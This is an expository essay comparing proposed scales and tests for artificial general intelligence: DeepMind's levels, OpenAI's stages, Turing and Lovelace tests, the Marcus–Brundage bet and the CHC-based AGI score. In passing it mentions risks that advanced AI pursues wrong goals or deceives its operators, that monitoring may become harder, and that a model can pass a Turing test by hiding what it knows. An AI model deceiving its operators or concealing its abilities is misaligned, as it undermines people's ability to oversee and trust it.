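More capable systems can be given more autonomy, but this isn't always desirable. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may still choose to drive for pleasure or to teach a learner. The risks also change with the level of autonomy. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills, and people who consult it may trust it too much. With fully autonomous agents, Morris and colleagues worry that systems may pursue the wrong goals and that power may become concentrated.

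In the row for consultants, a narrow system has to be Expert to be useful, but a general one only has to be Emerging. "Levels of AGI" explains that general systems are uneven, so an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or better at the task someone consults it about. The same reasoning applies to the coding agents of early 2026, which could work for hours even though Todd did not think any system had reached Competent AGI. People can give such a system a lot of autonomy in programming but very little elsewhere.

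### Degrees of generality

The grid has five levels of performance above zero but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the scheme a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. Forecasting an AI agent's impact, they argue, requires knowing how general it is. They propose five degrees above a null value, G.0, for a system that can't perform a task in any domain:

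- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game.
- **G.2:** a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** several domains that call on different cognitive abilities.
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** every human cognitive task in every domain.

They rate AlphaGo G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car G.2, because driving combines many related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both G.3. AlphaGo and the car would share the narrow column in the DeepMind grid, so the extra degrees record a real difference between them.

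Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy on their own scale, giving the Waymo car A.4 and ChatGPT-3.5 A.2. The car is more autonomous but less general, which supports DeepMind's decision to keep autonomy separate from generality.

The five degrees lack a standard of performance, which DeepMind's levels have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel specify the share of tasks for their top two degrees (a majority and all of them), which Morris and colleagues leave open, but they ask only that the agent operate "successfully" or "fulfil" the tasks. The system in the earlier example is G.4 if success means reaching the level of the median skilled adult, and G.5 if it means reaching the 10th percentile. The lack of a standard also helps explain why ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same rating, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say Claude can perform more advanced tasks.

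Testers could avoid both gaps by publishing the shares themselves, though they would still have to agree on the tasks. For the example system, G(10) = 1, G(50) = 0.6 and G(90) = 0.6 give a reader much more information than either "Expert" or "G.4".

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI built its scale from roles instead of percentiles. It showed employees five levels at a company meeting in July 2024 and planned to share them with investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward `Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

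1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024), relaying Bloomberg's report in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, writes that a Reasoner would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. PYMNTS, also relaying Bloomberg, writes that Agents would work for a user for several days.

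Roles are easier to picture than percentiles, since most managers know the difference between an adviser and an employee they can leave alone for a week. But none of the stages has a test or a pass mark, and small changes in wording greatly change what a system must do to qualify. Axios describes an Innovator as a system that aids in invention, which a good search engine arguably does already, while The Decoder describes one that can make new inventions itself. Axios also suspected that "human-level problem solving" would prove as hard to specify as AGI.

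The order of OpenAI's stages is also questionable. AlphaFold contributes to scientific discovery but can't hold a conversation, so it arguably reaches the fourth stage without having reached the first. The published definitions don't require a system to be general or to keep the abilities of earlier stages, though OpenAI could reply that it intended both conditions.

Goldman also noticed that AGI is not on the list. It could arrive at the fourth stage, the fifth or a later one. The Decoder matches the fifth stage to the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. This reading is reasonable, although an AI could outperform people at most individual jobs before a group of AIs could run a company.

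In 2026 OpenAI described its aims differently, as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy and giving everyone a "personal AGI", according to TechRadar. In September, executives said that the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese technology report from 钛媒体. Without a published scale, nobody outside the company can check that figure or work out what the last 20 percent contains, even though a percentage sounds more exact than a stage.

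An OpenAI essay of November 2026 proposed yet another kind of scale. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

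perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives every correct word 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

Perplexity is continuous, and testers can compute it without deciding what counts as a Reasoner. But it has no human baseline, which OpenAI would need because it wants to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people. Someone would have to establish which perplexity scores correspond to which human abilities, and the scores also depend on the text the testers choose. The first threshold would be based on whether people can still monitor the models. The thresholds would determine when developers need stronger safeguards, but they wouldn't replace the five stages.

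### Scales that put the bar lower or higher

Whoever designs a scale also decides where AGI begins. The research and advisory firm Forrester forecast in August 2025 that AGI would arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. In September 2026, Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the first stage.

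Forrester's "competent" has little in common with DeepMind's. To qualify, a system must work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision and meet other requirements, such as carrying out related tasks over several days. Morris and colleagues would put a system confined to one domain in the narrow column. Forrester wrote its criteria 13 months earlier, so it didn't loosen them to suit Astra, but they were undemanding from the start, and less demanding than Forrester's own general definition, which requires software to pursue goals "across domains". The announcement relies heavily on Astra's results in a set of unfamiliar games, but acknowledges that Astra loses what it learns there when the run ends, and offers no evidence on tasks that last for days.

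AI Futures, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, sets more specific milestones, which Todd prefers to the word AGI. Its Automated Coder could replace the entire software engineering staff of an AGI project, and its Superhuman AI Researcher could fully automate AI research and development. These milestones are roles, like OpenAI's stages, but each is defined by whose work the system must take over, so a company could in principle test whether a system had reached one by trying to do without those people.

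Percentiles can't show how far a system exceeds the best humans, so the group also compares leads. It counts a system as superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. This is easy to apply in chess because players have numerical ratings. If the median professional had a rating of 2,400 and the best human 2,800, a system would need 3,600. But there is no comparable rating for managing a team or comforting a patient, so "twice the lead" is undefined for those tasks.

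### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues modelled their approach on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. They credit those levels with making discussions of policy and progress clearer. Axios compared OpenAI's stages to the same driving levels.

The driving levels, however, describe how the car and a person divide the work. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. At Level 4 it drives without needing a person to take over, but only within set conditions, such as one city in good weather. At Level 5 it can drive wherever a person could. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the car to do, not on how well it drives, so two Level 4 cars may have very different accident rates.

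DeepMind's autonomy scale and OpenAI's stages are therefore closer to the driving levels than DeepMind's grid is. The grid rates systems by measured performance, which is harder to establish. Driving is also a single activity whose limits a manufacturer can state, for instance by naming the roads and the weather, while a general system has no such list of conditions. Morris and colleagues expect that a Level 5 self-driving car would be Narrow AI at the Exceptional or Superhuman level.

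The driving standard requires a manufacturer that claims Level 4 to specify where and when the claim applies, and a similar rule would be worth adopting for AI. A developer that claimed "Expert" would have to list the tasks covered and the share of them on which its system reaches that level. Readers could then tell a claim about most cognitive tasks from a claim about programming.

Even in their present form, levels have an advantage over a single threshold. They make some arguments about the word AGI unnecessary, because two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI may still agree about its level. Morris and colleagues place the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's older definition at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional.

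Levels also help with decisions that must be made before any system reaches the top of the scale. Morris and colleagues expect large-scale job losses to become a risk around Expert AGI, and the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, to emerge mainly at Exceptional and above. Some risks shrink as systems improve, since an Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes than a Competent one. A government that waited for a single announcement of AGI might prepare for these risks at the wrong time.

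But every extra level adds another boundary to dispute, and as Todd points out, generality and capability are both continuous, so any line across them is partly arbitrary. The names can also mislead. A company could advertise a chatbot as "Emerging AGI" even if it does most things no better than an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers document the levels a model reaches on different tasks, which would make such advertising harder.

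## Tests that set one demanding task

A ladder of levels depends on a list of tasks, and nobody has agreed on the list. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by choosing a single task so demanding that only a general system could do it. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Only a system with general ability can do the task.
2. This system did the task.
3. Therefore this system has general ability.

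The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Critics can dispute the first premise by arguing that a narrower system could do the task some other way, which careful testing can't settle. They can dispute the second by questioning the procedure, such as who judged the attempt and what counted as a pass.

### Turing's imitation game

The oldest of these tests predates the term AGI by almost half a century. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine replaced the man. The machine would do well if the interrogator was wrong as often as when a man played.

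Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of two five-digit numbers. The player takes 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong, as a person might. Turing accepted that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from people, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could pass.

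Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Others later mistook this forecast for a pass mark, and in 2014 the organisers of one event used it to declare that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that this may have made the judges more tolerant of its poor conversation.

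### What the experiments found

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the largest controlled three-party experiments, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the one that seemed human. Some models received only brief instructions and background information. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

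A system passed if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. Inattentive interrogators who guessed at random would let any system pass, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that people could identify a weak system. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with another 205 online workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead.

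| System | Persona | Time limit | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
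| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran 37 games in person with no time limit, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of them. They also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, as Turing had described, and interrogators were right in only 16. The model therefore failed Turing's own standard by a wide margin.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. Llama's share among online workers did fall from 65 percent at five minutes to 56 percent at fifteen, which gives this some support. But 56 percent is still a pass, and the games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted only 14 minutes on average. They also found that a game's length had no significant effect on the interrogator's accuracy. The model and its instructions are a likelier explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an older system, and its instructions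 were to use formal language, nearly the opposite of the persona that worked for Jones and Bergen.

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 also counts against the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because models have seen much less Finnish than English. They set no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. They also had the model write its own role instructions, to reduce their own influence on its performance. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Many judges assumed that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. When they gave this as their reason, they were right in 2 of 23 judgements and wrong in 15.

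The Finnish result is weaker than it looks. There were so few games that judges who are right about two times in three could have produced it. The study also did not include ELIZA, which would have tested whether the judges could catch a poor imitator. The judges asked only about five questions each on average, even though the games were long. Speech may also be harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time.

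Together, the experiments make it reasonable to accept that some models pass the usual version of the test, a short typed conversation with non-expert judges. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of several hours, expert judges and rewards for accuracy, any of which might change the result.

### The Lovelace tests

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci objected that the Turing test encourages builders to trick people. They wanted evidence that a machine had originated something, and named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who doubted that a computing engine could originate anything.

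*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) sets three conditions for passing: the machine produces an output, it could repeat the process that led to it, and its designer can't explain how it produced the output. The second condition rules out flukes. The third makes the result depend on what counts as an explanation. The developers of a language model usually can't say why it chose a particular metaphor, so almost any poem would pass if an explanation had to include such reasons. Nothing would pass if tracing every calculation were enough, because the developers could in principle do that. Turing had wanted to allow machines whose makers couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked, and he treated this lack of understanding as an ordinary result of experimental engineering.

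Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, says people thought the original Lovelace Test was unbeatable and proposes a more practical one. A human evaluator asks for a type of work and sets conditions in ordinary language, for example a story about a lighthouse keeper, told backwards, in which nobody speaks. The evaluator decides whether the result meets the conditions, and a referee rejects demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's first premise is that creating some types of work, including stories, requires a wide range of human-level abilities.

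Evaluators keep setting challenges until the system fails. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed per evaluator. If a system passes three challenges from one evaluator, six from another and none from a third, it scores 3. Testers can use the score to compare systems, but they can't use it to certify a system because there is no pass mark. The test also takes a lot of human work.

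### Making coffee and earning a degree

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a physical test in which a machine must enter an ordinary home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and some water, and work out how to use whatever coffee maker the household owns. The test has no official judge or time limit, but anyone can see whether the machine has made coffee. The difficulty comes from the unfamiliar house, since a vending machine can make coffee in a setting that its manufacturer controls.

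Goertzel's robot student test uses an existing institution. A machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and has to earn a degree. The examiners are the judges and the degree requirements are the pass mark, so nobody has to invent a standard. A degree also takes years and covers many kinds of work. (The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test goes further, from degrees to jobs.)

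Current systems are much better at university exams than at handling unfamiliar objects, so they are closer to earning a degree than to making a cup of coffee. How close they are to a degree depends on which parts of student life count. An online course with written exams would suit a language model well, but a chemistry degree with laboratory classes would also require it to handle equipment. A system without a body automatically fails the coffee test, though it could still be an AGI by DeepMind's definition.

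### How a narrower route defeats the test

Chess once seemed likely to require general intelligence, because people who play it well can also plan, concentrate, learn from their mistakes and do many other things. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won by searching around 200 million positions a second and evaluating them with rules that its builders had tuned.

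The mistake was to assume that if people need general ability for a task, every system does too. Until computers played chess, the only strong players anyone had seen were people. The same mistake is possible with any task, because nobody can list in advance all the ways of doing it. A robot trained in thousands of kitchens might be able to make coffee in almost any home but still be unable to make a bed.

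An interrogator in the Turing test can expose a chess program by changing the subject, so the test seems better protected against narrow systems. However, the rules don't require interrogators to cover any particular topic. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies, interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The median game had eight messages, too few to cover many fields of human endeavour.

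The effect of the persona is stronger evidence. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators in 36 percent of games without it and 73 percent with it. The persona changed the model's manner and can't have made it better at mathematics or planning, yet it turned a fail into a pass. Interrogators were also especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something, so a model can improve its chances by hiding what it knows.

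Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems rather than directly testing intelligence. They don't accept that the models succeeded by simple tricks alone, since a system has to seem more human than half of the real people it faces. That is fair, because holding a coherent conversation on whatever a stranger brings up takes considerable ability and is far more than ELIZA could do. But a system that can do this can't necessarily do most intellectual work, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse just by looking up stored replies.

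Judges with specialist knowledge may find gaps that others miss. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Language as a gateway to other abilities

The best defence of the first premise is that some tasks contain the others. Computer scientists call a problem "complete" for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve the others. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete" in a similar sense, because predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, to predict the word after "the murderer was" at the end of a detective story, a model may have to work out who did it.

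One objection is that some people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models, unlike people, don't cleanly separate linguistic and reasoning abilities. The models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

This is a much better argument than anyone had for chess, because models trained on text turned out to write code and pass exams in many subjects, while Deep Blue's skill never spread to other tasks. But a model can predict nearly all the words in a library and still reason badly, since few of them depend on difficult reasoning. The models of early 2026 had an excellent command of language but still had the gaps Todd listed, such as visual navigation. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have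 read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better.

Even if Agüera y Arcas is right, the Turing test is a poor measure of the command of language his argument requires. GPT-4.5 had the same command of language with or without the persona, and ELIZA, which had none, still won nearly a quarter of its five-minute games.

### Ten tasks instead of one

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a bet based on ten tasks instead of one. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus has since cited the tasks to dispute the AGI claims of September 2026.

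Judges chosen by both men will have broad discretion to decide the outcome. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task using modest resources, which the bet suggests means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A system can get credit for a task it hasn't done yet if the judges think it could do it on those terms.

No ruling is due before the end of 2027, so all ten tasks are formally open. For each task, the table gives the closest evidence from the headline results of the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A dash means none of those results comes close to the task.

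| Task | Human standard | Closest headline result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | Ordinary adult | — |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | — |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | — |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness |
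| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | — |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The very best | — |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best | — |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The very best | A proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, from a different OpenAI model |
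| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | The very best | Astra formalised that proposed proof, according to OpenAI |

None of this evidence meets the terms of the bet. The proposed proof had not yet been independently checked, and one formalised proof falls well short of the 20 out of 20 papers that the clarified tenth task requires. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

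A system without general ability is less likely to pass a list of tasks than a single task, because a shortcut for one task may be useless for the next. Suppose such a system has an even chance of finding a shortcut for each task. It would pass a one-task test half the time. On a list of ten tasks, it would complete eight or more only about 5 percent of the time if the chances were independent (56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes).

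The chances aren't independent, though. Tasks 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 all consist of reading or writing text, and the ninth could too if the discovery were theoretical. That makes eight, so a system that could neither watch a film nor learn a video game could still pass, and skill with text alone might account for the whole result. The bet also has no task that involves robotics or requires getting along with people. Replacing two of the writing tasks with, say, a negotiation and a week of teaching would make a pass considerably better evidence of generality.

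The list is also so hard that failing it wouldn't show much. A system that did the first six tasks perfectly would still need to do two of the last four, which are at the limits of what the most skilled people can do. A system that matched a good professional in every field could therefore fail to meet the terms of the bet.

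## Scoring systems against human cognitive abilities

Marcus and Brundage chose the ten tasks in their bet by judgement, and most of them turned out to test skill with text. Psychologists have worked for more than a century on what intelligence tests should include, and two groups of AI researchers have drawn on psychology to decide what a test for AGI should cover. One group produces a single percentage, called an AGI score, and the other produces a profile of ten percentiles.

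### How psychologists map human abilities

Almost all major clinical intelligence tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory classifies mental abilities using the correlations among test scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other.

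Suppose 1,000 people take four tests in vocabulary, general knowledge, mentally rotating shapes and mentally folding paper. Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, and scores on the two spatial tests correlate at 0.6. Each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at about 0.3. A psychologist would infer that the verbal tests share one underlying ability, the spatial tests share another, and something more general affects all four. With dozens of tests, such groupings are hard to see by eye, so researchers find them with a statistical method called factor analysis.

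CHC theory arranges human cognitive abilities in three levels. The top level is general intelligence. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as acquired knowledge, processing speed and reasoning about new problems. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which face goes with which name.

The method relies on correlations, which depend on differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly every adult has colour constancy, for example, so it does little to separate one person's score from another's, yet Brooks listed it among the things that were hard for AI. A list of abilities drawn from differences between people could therefore omit some that everyone has but some machines lack.

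### From the map to an AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The paper adapts the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI. Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, is a co-author.

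| Domain | Points | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture, 2 each | Top grade in two sciences in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit |
| Reading and writing | Reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3, letters 1 | 4 out of 6 on the essays in a US graduate admissions exam |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, 2 each | Over 90% on a set of algebra problems |
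| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4, deduction 2, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Fewer than 15 errors in sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning |
| Working memory | Visual 4, text 2, sound 2, combining senses 2 | 85% at noticing when a picture or sound matches the one two steps earlier |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words, after 48 hours' worth of other experience |
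| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, not inventing facts 4 | Invented answers to under 5% of short factual questions, without a search engine |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Over 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of them on reading clocks |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | No more transcription errors than people make |
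| Speed | Ten kinds of simple task, 1 each | As fast as the average well-educated adult |

In people, performance on new reasoning problems strongly predicts performance on other tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this carries over to AI systems, so they weight all ten domains equally, though they admit that other weights would be reasonable. Some of the smaller weights are hard to defend. For example, moving a mouse pointer quickly earns one point, the same as adaptation, which is the ability to work out an unstated rule and drop it when it stops working.

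The definition specifies tasks but doesn't supply a finished test. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may reach different totals. To catch contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to reword questions or try similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also keep some items private, including two sets of Raven's matrices for testing induction, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. A system earns no points if it scores below the human median, one point between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points at or above the 90th percentile. Graders score the system once with the puzzles as pictures and once with the puzzles described in words, so a system that can't see can still earn half the points.

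The standard for "a well-educated adult" varies between tests. The top Advanced Placement grade often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who sat the exam. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile, while the speed tests require only an average score.

Matching the average on every test is a demanding standard. About half of all well-educated adults are slower than average on any one speed test, so as a group they would earn about five of the ten points for speed. They would lose about three more on the six fluency tests, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, which also compare the system with a typical well-educated adult. Well-educated adults would therefore average at most about 92, not counting points they would lose on tasks such as generating a video of a bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 describes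 someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than having a degree, so a score of 57 does not mean that a system has 57 percent of a typical graduate's abilities.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
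| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. In the current version, GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 13 of those points coming from mathematics and reasoning. Another 10 come from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked as tested. GPT-5 gained nothing in speed, partly because "thinking" time counts against a system and GPT-5 was slow to process images and sound.

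A system can score zero in the detailed results and still have considerable ability. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, it must exceed 80 percent on all five benchmarks, so a model that scored 79 on each would get zero, the same as a model that can't process images. Similarly, proficiency at one of the five perception tasks earns two points and proficiency at all five earns four, with no score in between. As a result, a model could improve for a year without gaining a point and then gain several at once.

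The zeros for long-term memory storage are easier to interpret because both models failed in every category. The tester presents material in one session and asks about it in a new one, with external tools such as web search switched off. Between the two sessions, the system has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. In one task, it is introduced to several fictional people and later has to say which one was the botanist. In another, it learns an invented cipher and its name, and two days later has to encrypt a message with it. A user may also tell it to always use the Oxford comma, and it should still do so a week later without a reminder.

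Most adults would find some of this hard, but they would remember something. A language model normally stops changing once its training ends. It can use the text in its context window, which is all the text it can consider at one time, but a new session starts with an empty window. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

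Developers get around the problem by giving models context windows long enough to hold an entire codebase, or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one domain to make up for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts are expensive, make it harder for a model to attend to what matters, and won't be enough for work that builds up over days or weeks. The expense may well shrink as computing gets cheaper, but the objection about longer work is stronger, because a colleague who had to reread the whole project file every morning would be slow regardless of the expense.

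In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the AGI score was of little help when people began arguing about GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later. Forrester complained that Marcus had helped write this definition but was now judging Astra by the ten tasks in his bet, some of which Forrester said looked more like superintelligence. His description of the tasks is fair, but the bet predates the definition by ten months. The definition would not have supported the claim that AGI had arrived either, unless somebody had tested Astra and given it 100. Astra loses what it learns in a game when the run ends, which suggests that memory storage would still have been a problem.

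### Nine strong domains and one missing

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose performance is limited by its weakest parts, but their scoring rule adds up the domain scores. They point out that a system could therefore score 90 with no long-term memory storage. They call the total a convenience that could mislead, and recommend publishing the full profile with it.

Someone who wants a single number could still choose a stricter kind of average. If each domain score *s* runs from 0 to 100, then

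arithmetic mean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) ÷ 10,

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10),

harmonic mean = 10 ÷ (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*₁₀).

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more heavily, and testers treat it as zero when any domain score is zero.

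| Domain scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| Nine at 100, one at 30 | 93 | 89 | 81 |
| Ten at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The system with a missing domain ranks far above the one that scores 60 in everything by the arithmetic mean, but far below it by the geometric mean, which seems right if the missing domain is memory. Oddly, though, a single point in the missing domain lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63 and puts that system ahead again, even though a memory that scores 1 out of 100 is hardly more useful than none.

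Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using the whole range of means instead of picking one. All three belong to a family with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*).

*M*ₚ is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The lower the exponent, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati computes *M*ₚ for exponents from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

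| Model | Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric (*p* = 0) | *p* = −0.5 | Harmonic (*p* = −1) | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

These figures use the earlier total of 58 for GPT-5. The stricter measure cuts both models' scores by more than half but increases the ratio between them from about two to more than three.

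GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. It is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, and the result depends on that substitute. With ten domains and one zero, making the substitute 1,000 times smaller halves the geometric mean, so a billionth would have given GPT-5 a score of 8, and a thousandth would have given it about 31. Nothing about GPT-5 favours one of these substitutes over the others, and the overall average of 24 also depends partly on the choice.

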